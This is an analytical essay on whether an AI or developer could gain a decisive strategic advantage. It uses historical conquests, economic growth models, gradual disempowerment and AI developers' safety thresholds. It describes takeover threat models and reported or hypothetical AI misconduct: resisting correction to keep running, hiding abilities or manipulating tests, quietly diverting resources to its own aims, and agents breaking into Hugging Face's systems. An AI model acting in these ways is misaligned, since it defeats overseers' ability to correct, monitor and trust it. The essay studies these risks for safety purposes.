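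The role of Cortés's allies partly supports each side of the argument. Someone comparing 500 Spaniards with millions of Aztec subjects would have expected Cortés to lose. Counting his whole coalition could have let them foresee the victory, but they might then have expected the Tlaxcalans, who supplied most of the soldiers, to rule Mexico afterwards. Spain ended up in control instead. Totals may predict which coalition wins but be a poor guide to which member will dominate it.

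An AI system could also find human allies, as Karnofsky expected. It might understand its opponents better than they understand it, as Cortés did after two decades of Spanish conquest in the Caribbean. But Cortés could get men, horses and ships from outside Mexico, whereas AI runs on hardware that people built and can inspect. Smallpox also helped the Spaniards, though they hadn't planned it. An AI system would have to make a comparable weapon, and the conquests are no evidence that it could.

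The three cases are also all successes. In 1528, seven years after Tenochtitlan fell, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. A forecaster estimating how often small forces win needs to count such failures too. The successes show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but they don't show how likely that is.

### Britain in China and India

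The First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, is a clearer case of better technology beating greater numbers. Britain's expedition grew to about 20,000 troops, against a Chinese army with perhaps 800,000 on its rolls. Steamships could tow sailing warships up rivers, so the British chose where to fight and met only part of the Chinese army at a time. When they took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, they threatened Beijing's grain supply. China then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid an indemnity.

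The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's output in 1820 was about six times Britain's, while its output per person was about a third of Britain's. Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, therefore gives China a score about twice as high as Britain's in 1820. By 1850 the two scores were roughly equal. The war fell between those dates, so Beckley's measure comes much closer to the result than GDP does, but it would not have predicted such an easy British victory. Estimates of output for this period are rough. The number of well-armed soldiers each government could bring to the same place also mattered more than either measure.

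A developer with a better AI system might also be able to choose its contests, attacking weak computers or entering unprotected markets while avoiding its rivals' strengths. But Britain wanted trade and concessions from China, and the Qing dynasty went on governing the country until 1912. A decisive strategic advantage requires dominating everyone else in the world, which is much harder than winning a war against a larger opponent.

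British rule in India shows how a small group can keep control after winning. Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers at Plassey in 1757, most of them Indian, against a Bengali army of perhaps 50,000. He had made a secret deal with one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle and became the new ruler. The East India Company then used Indian taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who helped it conquer more of India. The Company could therefore grow without first becoming richer than the country it was taking over.

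Around 1900, about 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, held the senior government posts in a country of almost 300 million people. But the government also included hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, police officers and soldiers, as well as princes who ruled under British supervision. The mixed-organisation view describes this better than a comparison of all the British with all the Indians.

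British rule in India depended on Indians continuing to cooperate. In 1857 the East India Company had at least five Indian soldiers for every British one, and much of its Bengal army rebelled. Britain regained control with help from other Indian troops, and afterwards kept roughly one British soldier for every two Indian ones. Britain left in 1947, when it could no longer afford to govern a country where so many people wanted independence.

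The British never had a way to govern India without Indians. An AI system would also depend on people, but only until it had robots to run the power stations and factories. British rule is therefore a reasonable model for a period when AI still needs people, but a poor one for what might follow.

### The Second World War

Supporters of the aggregate comparison can point to the Second World War, in which the side with the larger economies won. Mark Harrison's estimates in *The Economics of World War II* (1998) put the Allies' combined GDP at about twice the Axis powers' in 1942 and more than three times as much in 1944. Germany and Japan often fought better than their opponents early in the war, but as it went on, the Allies could replace their losses, train more people and learn from their mistakes.

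Harrison's figures don't predict the early campaigns. In 1939 Britain and France together produced somewhat more than Germany, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. France had no time to turn its remaining resources into an army. Total resources decide a contest only if it lasts long enough for both sides to use them, so the likely speed of an AI conflict matters a great deal. If an attack took hours, data centres still under construction would make no difference.

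GDP also doesn't measure how much of a country's output can be used for war. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only about two-thirds the size of Germany's, but it built roughly four times as many tanks. The Soviet government had concentrated production on a few designs and severely cut civilian consumption. Two AI developers with equal hardware could differ as much in strategic advantage if one used its chips to serve customers and the other used them for research or weapons.

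The war also shows that quality often depends on quantity. The United States could build the first atomic bombs because it had enough scientists, electricity and industry to do so while fighting Germany and Japan. Similarly, training the best AI models takes a lot of computing power. A small project could still find a better method, but the developer with the most hardware can try more methods and make more use of whatever works.

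An important limit of the comparison with AI is that AI can be copied quickly. Factories in Detroit or the Urals needed months to make new weapons, and neither side could copy its best soldiers, but an AI developer could install an improvement on all its instances within hours. That would help large developers, which have more hardware to run the improved model, but it would also help a rival that stole the model catch up.

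### Advantage before economic growth

A forecaster who expects the larger economy to win may wait for AI to appear in economic statistics before worrying about a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argued that this would often be too late. He focused on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This need not coincide with a visible takeover.

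Advances in AI could cause both economic growth and a point of no return, but each might depend on different abilities and follow after a different delay. Speeding up the world economy requires automating many jobs for less than it costs to employ people, then building factories and replacing established companies. Influencing a government might take only one very able system. Kokotajlo imagined one that cost a million dollars a day to run and became the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0003% of the world's output today, which is too little to notice in growth figures.

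Growth could also stay low if countries in a cold war kept their best AI research to themselves. In another of his scenarios, a government combines the country's computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. Running one instance nonstop would cost about $88 million a year. Almost no employer would pay that for ordinary work, but a government might pay it for a better military strategy.

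As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo noted that European empires had taken most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700. World growth did not accelerate strongly until about 1850. In his view, it was already fairly clear by 1700 that the West would dominate, and people elsewhere could have done little to prevent it.

Asian history makes that date doubtful. In 1700 the Mughal and Qing empires governed most of India and China, and Europeans held little more than ports there. Britain conquered India mainly between 1757 and 1849, and defeated China only after it had steamships. Europeans had advantages at sea well before industrial growth, but their advantages on land in Asia took much longer to become decisive. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and said that AI's point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after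 it.

His main argument requires only that the skills useful for gaining power differ from those that raise output, so it doesn't depend on Europe. The history of weapons has many examples of this difference. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power within days in 1945 without noticeably raising world output. AI's present income, less than 0.2% of world output, is therefore weak evidence that a strategic advantage is far away.

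### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Economic growth could also be a way to gain a decisive advantage. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this without attacking anyone. It could not if every country grew at the same rate. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. Growth may then become faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses this equation:

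Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and k is the same for every country. A larger starting economy grows faster, so its lead widens. Suppose one country starts with 60% of the world's output, the rest of the world has 40%, and the two don't trade or share technology. If T is the time the leader's output would take to become infinite under the equation, the leader's share of world output rises to 67% at 0.5T, 86% at 0.9T and 98% at 0.99T.

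Real growth would stop accelerating once technology neared its limits. The equation shows only that a country can pull ahead by starting out larger, even if it has no special ability to grow.

Trade changes the result because the United States has about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

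No country makes everything it needs, however. For example, the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half the world's output before the cut would still have more than half afterwards, and an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to end trade to get better terms.

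Davidson finds another objection more convincing: rivals can copy what the leader invents. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology from abroad. DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Even if AI research happened entirely in the United States, American companies would want to sell AI services to factories in countries such as Germany. Those factories would use the services to build better robots, which would build more robots in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most new production to be outside it too.

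The leader would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this, and its own companies would oppose that. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might block them anyway, or a bloc of allies that wanted to exclude authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country would worry less, because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

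In a discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because there would be no human employees who knew the secrets and could leak them or sell them to a spy. The reader thought that even a small country could outgrow everyone if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those last two conditions are big assumptions, because every other government would have a reason to attack the country or cut off its trade if its economy was about to overtake the rest of the world's.

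Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have resources that no one on Earth could match. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 60% of the resources in space. If not, space would preserve its lead without increasing it.

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, though he calls the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If a company began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

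Davidson at first expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion even if nobody else built anything. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI software might improve a lot before the company started building. Even so, the company would have to keep its monopoly throughout, and a government with an army would have to let it become more powerful than the state.

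### Defenders with AI of their own

Any leader in AI would face opponents who also had AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases *My response to AI 2027* (2025) on this point. In the worse of the AI 2027 scenario's two endings, an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the scenario makes the leading AI much more powerful but hardly improves everyone else's defences, even though it has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

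His example for disease multiplies three effects. Better air would cut transmission fourfold, quick detection of infections threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known. One case infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. If the three measures together cut that number by a factor of 18, each case would infect fewer than one other person, and an outbreak would die out. This assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. An attacker could also design a disease to get around them, or release several diseases at once.

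Buterin accepts that such a war would be extremely dangerous even with these defences. But the defences would not have to work perfectly, because an AI system that already had a strong position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing. The aim is therefore to deter an attack, which requires much less than the ability to win a war.

The defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control their own physical security, the leading AI must not be able to hack all of their systems at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin is optimistic about preventing hacking in the long run, because developers could use AI to find flaws before they release their software. To counter persuasion, he proposes giving officials and ordinary people AI assistants that work only for them.

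Buterin also admits that these measures may be unrealistic on a short timetable. People must install filters and replace old computers before an attack, and a government that had the technology might not bother to deploy it. His argument shows that a large advantage over today's world may not be a large advantage over the world that AI would create. But a rival AI helps only if it doesn't side with the leading one, and in AI 2027's worse ending, the leading American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

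If Buterin is right, racing to put one well-intentioned developer far ahead could make everyone less safe, because the other developers could no longer resist if its system turned out to be dangerous. He therefore wants AI technology to spread enough to preserve a balance of power, though he also supports slowing down the most advanced AI.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Whether anyone could resist the best AI depends partly on how far behind the other AIs are. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) places the rivals of a fictional company, OpenBrain, three to nine months behind it.

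At the end of 2026, the gap between the top two developers was much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index within eight days of Fable's release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six months.

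These figures count against the idea that one project already has a large lead in ability, and they support Davidson's view that methods spread quickly. But benchmark scores may miss important differences, as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra on Epoch AI's own work suggests. In cybersecurity, where Buterin's defenders most need to keep up, Epoch put open models six to seven months behind in October. The comparisons also leave out models that developers use internally before releasing them, or never release.

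More hardware can make up for a short delay in some kinds of work. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling thirteenfold a year, a developer three months behind pays about 1.9 times as much for the same performance, and one six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much. A rival three months behind with twice the hardware could therefore match the leader's output on tasks that both their models can do. The extra hardware would not let it do tasks that only the leader's model can do.

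A three-month lead would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated research, as in Yudkowsky's example of a project seven days ahead. At ten times today's speed, the leader would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress in those three months, and at 32 times, eight years' worth. Rivals who automated their research later would catch up only if they could copy the leader's discoveries or had enough hardware to move faster. The leader would still need time to turn its discoveries into weapons, factories or control of other people's computers, and its rivals could use that time to respond.

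## What each comparison predicts about loss of control

A developer far ahead of its rivals may still be unable to control its own AI. Under the per-system comparison, the danger comes from a single model that can resist correction and tends to do so. It might resist without being hostile to people, because staying in operation would help it finish its task. People could then lose control within days, and testing each new model would give them their best chance of a warning.

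Under the aggregate comparison, people could lose control even if every model passed its tests, because AI would be doing so much of the work that companies and governments depend on. This could happen suddenly, as in the revolt Karnofsky describes, or gradually. The gradual version does not require AI systems to act together, so people who hold the mixed-organisation view can accept it too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. Handing work to AI doesn't meet this standard while people can still replace the systems or take the decisions back. But people could be alive and rich and still be permanently disempowered.

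### Failures among many programs

A rare fault in one model can cause frequent failures if enough instances are running. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of a million. A developer that tried it on 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 100 million instances then each did ten tasks a day, they would take about 1,000 dangerous actions every day.

Programs can also cause trouble together even when each one works as its owner intended. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

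At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon started selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster, since it could sell another 900 contracts for every 10,000 traded.

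Share indexes had already fallen about 4% that day, and they fell another 5–6% within minutes. Many traders withdrew, and a few shares sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices had recovered by about three o'clock.

None of these programs was intelligent in any general sense, so the crash is good evidence that people can lose control of a system in which no single part is dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that they could lose control permanently, because people could still halt trading and cancel the most extreme trades, and they regained control within half an hour. The interaction between programs may not have been the whole cause. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

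### Gradual disempowerment

Trading programs were easy to halt because little else depended on them for those few seconds. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if whole societies came to depend on AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have an incentive to serve people partly because they need people's work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, that incentive will weaken, even if nobody intends harm.

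Companies replace workers with AI to cut costs, so wages make up less of total income and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. AI also takes over decisions about hiring, buying and investment, because companies that insist on human approval are slower than their competitors.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run public services and serve in the police and army. AI could reduce all three needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in that position to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often give them less say.

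A general strike shows how people could lose this influence without becoming poorer. Suppose a government collects 80 units of tax from wages and 20 from companies. A strike that stopped all wages would cost it at least 80% of its revenue. If AI raises revenue from company taxes to 900 units and wages stay the same, the strike would cost the government only about 8%. This is similar to a removal test applied to the government's budget.

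Culture has depended on human minds to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined or killed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and AI systems could pass ideas to each other without people. Harmful beliefs could then keep spreading even if they ruined the people who held them.

Losing human control in one area makes losses in other areas harder to reverse. People who lose their wages would normally vote for redistribution, but a government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to respond. AI companies can spend their growing income on lobbying for lighter rules. If popular culture presents human judgement as slow and unsafe, voters may ask for less human control.

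Each step could also look sensible to whoever takes it. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients more accurately helps them, and a country that refuses to use AI in its army may be easier to attack. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the overall loss of control.

### Whether the owners would lose power too

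In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. If people own the AI systems, the owners would receive the income that once went to workers and would decide what culture to pay for. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could take more than half of those wages in tax and give the money to people.

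Davidson finds it hardest to see how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would lose power. If developers had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), these leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and the leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that a world where everybody loses power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

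Kulveit replied that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution rather than any particular person, so officials would eventually only approve its decisions.

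One reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up most of what power remained, knowing what had happened to them and to Louis XVI of France. The objection is strong because the people who took power from kings already had armies or could raise them. The example shows that rulers can keep formal authority after losing real power, but it is poor evidence that they would lose real power without fighting to keep it.

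A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a different reason why leaders might fail to act. Some might accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it likes with their property. The others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

Davidson also describes a stronger version of the theory he criticises. In this version, there are about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, and AI mostly does what its users want but puts some resources into worthless aims of its own. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't.

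Suppose, for example, that a cautious investor and a careless one each start with $100. The cautious investor earns 10% a year. The careless one uses an AI system that earns 30% a year, but only 20 percentage points of that go to the investor. The AI reinvests the other 10 for its own purposes, also at 30%.

| After 20 years | Cautious investor | Careless investor |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth under the investor's control | $673 | $3,834 |
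| Wealth under the AI's control | $0 | $15,171 |
| Investor's share of the total | 100% | 20% |

The careless investor ends up almost six times as rich as the cautious one, so carelessness makes sense for anyone competing with other people. But if everyone were careless, people would control only a fifth of the wealth, and their share would keep shrinking. The example assumes the AI can keep and reinvest money that legally belongs to someone else. If an owner or court could recover the $15,171, the problem would end, which supports Davidson's view that the theory needs some misalignment.

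Davidson adds that people could study a gradual problem as it developed, and would have powerful AI to help solve it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology, that scenarios such as Kulveit's include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, new political movements and people's dislike of being pushed. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise cause a major social conflict before AI had taken over much work.

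Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. Whether resistance would succeed depends on when it happened, because Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and elections to lose their force over time. In the tax example, a strike would do the government about ten times as much damage at the beginning as at the end. Opposition strong enough to prevent the outcome early on might therefore achieve little twenty years later.

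The mechanism is most convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose influence to a few owners and officials. It explains less well how those owners and officials would lose their own influence, unless their AI was also misaligned.

### Giving up decisions in conversation

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about how people hand judgement to AI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to find those that could give people false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Taking an AI system's advice did not count by itself, since someone who follows good tax advice may be better able to do what they want.

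Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of them, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send unchanged. The problem had become more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse, and contribute to gradual disempowerment, without meaning to.

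Even a low rate can affect many people. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, one in a thousand would be 100,000. But the study measured the potential for harm in conversations and couldn't follow what users did afterwards. It also examined consumer use, whereas Kulveit's theory depends mostly on what companies and governments do. *Who's in Charge?* suggests a possible connection between the two. If teams of people and AI make decisions that fit human values less well but still outcompete teams without AI, a growing share of important work could drift away from those values.

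### A population that needs no people

People can only be sure of being able to take decisions back from AI while it still depends on people. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone in Planned Obsolescence for when that dependence would end, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they would need to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

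No test of a single model could show that AI had reached this milestone. Suppose a model can run power stations and chip factories, but people still do most of the physical work. If those people died, there might be too few robots to keep the electricity on. The same model could be part of a self-sufficient population in a world with enough robots. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after AI can run it, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

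The AI population also has to replace what wears out. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If they lasted five years on average, AI would have to make the equivalent of four million H100s a year to keep the number steady, as well as mine the materials and maintain the factories. AI systems that survived for decades on old chips and scrap would not count as self-sufficient.

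Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His reasons are mostly physical. Robots' hands are far less capable than human ones, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week costs too much to use widely. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also unwritten, so AI might take decades to restart one if the staff disappeared. Cotra expects AI to learn that knowledge beforehand, because companies would profit from automating the work.

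In March 2026 Cotra wrote that AI was already starting to meet predictions she had made in January, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026). This is a reason to take short forecasts about software seriously. It has less bearing on self-sufficiency, which also depends on how quickly people build robots and factories.

AI would have to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but it could take control earlier by persuading or forcing people to do the physical work it could not yet do. Cotra asked whether a large AI population might need only a thousand people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Lee thought it would need tens of millions, because mines, cables and power lines are spread across the world. He thought AI could take control this way at least a decade before it was fully self-sufficient, but hoped that people would refuse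 to do the work.

Self-sufficiency also doesn't imply that people have lost control, since they might own the robots and be able to switch them off. Cotra forecast the two separately for 2026, giving self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance and an unrecoverable loss of control a 0.5% chance, according to a summary in Planned Obsolescence.

### What developers' thresholds test

AI developers' safety frameworks specify which abilities call for stronger precautions. Most of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, apply to one model at a time. A model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The revision also added research areas, such as whether a model can hide its abilities, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down, according to Axios' *OpenAI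 updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is an exception, because a developer can reach it in two ways. One is to build a superhuman AI research scientist, which depends on what one system can do. The other is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. This measures the combined effect of all the company's AI, staff and computers.

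Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes more use of totals. Anthropic's models would reach its threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also reach it if AI progress reached twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and automation could plausibly be the main cause.

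Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, a year's gain would be 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

An earlier version could have meant doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, as in the example with λ at 0.5, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 41%.

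| Threshold | What would meet it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | A model with High or Critical abilities | One model |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (first test) | A superhuman AI research scientist | One system |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (second test) | A generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Total effect |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Capable AI with sensitive access that people rely on heavily | A system and how people use it |
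| Anthropic, AI research (first test) | Models that can replace the whole research staff | AI's ability against a stated group |
| Anthropic, AI research (second test) | A doubling in the speed of AI progress | Total effect |

Total effects are harder to miss than a hidden ability, but they may appear late. By the time a company is sure that progress has doubled, its AI may already have done much of the research for the next model. Progress could also speed up because the company bought more chips, so someone has to judge how much of the change came from automation. A test of one model can give an earlier warning if the model shows its full ability in the test, but Anthropic acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

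OpenAI's thresholds are likely to change. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in a model it was developing. It was also rewriting its framework after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated in that incident, so testing one instance at a time might not have predicted it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company for deciding itself whether its threshold has been met. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks and for hiding its abilities, but none tested it for self-improvement.

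Neither company's thresholds for AI research would detect the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe in the rest of society. AI could be running most of a country's tax offices, courts and newspapers without any new model being more dangerous than earlier ones. Anthropic does recognise a related problem, arguing that the overall risk depends on all developers, so one company cannot make the world safe by restricting only its own models.

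### Safety that rests on limited ability

A developer can argue that its AI can't do serious harm, or that it wouldn't even if it could. Under Anthropic's policy, developers should make such an argument for AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems. They should show that the AI will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first, the argument may rest heavily on the AI's limited ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence from monitoring, and evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive people or sabotage their work.

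An argument that relies on models' limited ability gets weaker each time the models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Someone who accepts the per-system comparison should find this worrying even if AI still does only a small share of the world's work.

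### Measuring how much people still oversee

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI research has been automated and how that affects human oversight. It focuses mainly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 changes to its code each week and carefully review 600 of them. AI then raises the number of changes to 10,000, and better tools let the staff review 1,800. They now review three times as many changes, but the number left unreviewed has risen from 400 to 8,200. If every change needs review, the oversight gap has grown about twentyfold. It would grow less if AI made fewer mistakes than people and some changes no longer needed checking.

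Companies could fairly easily collect several of the measures, including the number of researchers, how they divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of staff, and what AI systems have permission to do. They could also record how often AI makes important decisions, how many errors reviewers missed, and any incidents in which AI undermined its overseers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of this confidentially, because companies may not want rivals to see it.

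No single measure is reliable. The share of money spent on computing could rise because chips became more expensive, and a company could keep all its researchers while they understood less and less of the work. Several measures together are more informative. For example, if AI were making more of the important decisions and reviewers were also finding more faults in its work, the company would have good reason to slow down.

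Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading developers plan to rely increasingly on AI for their safety work. If people check everything it does, they will slow progress, but if they stop checking, they may give AI the power to take over. Measuring oversight can show which choice a company is making, but it can't remove the competitive pressure to check less.

The proposal covers only AI research. A similar measure for a government might be how long its essential services could run without AI, or how often officials reject an AI system's recommendation and succeed in doing something else. An official who approves every recommendation might have good reason to trust the system, so the second measure would be useful only if someone also tested whether the official could overrule the system.

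### How the wording changes the risk

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked one group of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the true probability for the second question cannot be higher than for the first. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

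Adding a 100-year time limit to the first question left the median at 5%. The limit should have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged, so these figures are too rough for a forecaster to read much into a difference of a few percentage points. Both wordings also combine extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who thought extinction almost impossible and one who thought it the only serious danger could both have answered 5%.

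In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute classified outcomes by the number of deaths. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave medians of about 0.4% and 2%. Both groups' estimates were four to five times higher for the less extreme disaster, but neither question covered a future in which everyone lived comfortably but had no influence.

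A survey to measure gradual disempowerment would need a separate question about that future. The question would need to specify whether "people" means everyone or most people, because Davidson thinks it fairly likely that most people would lose power to a small group, but much less likely that the small group would lose it too. Kulveit and Davidson could therefore give very different answers about all of humanity while largely agreeing about the danger to an ordinary citizen.
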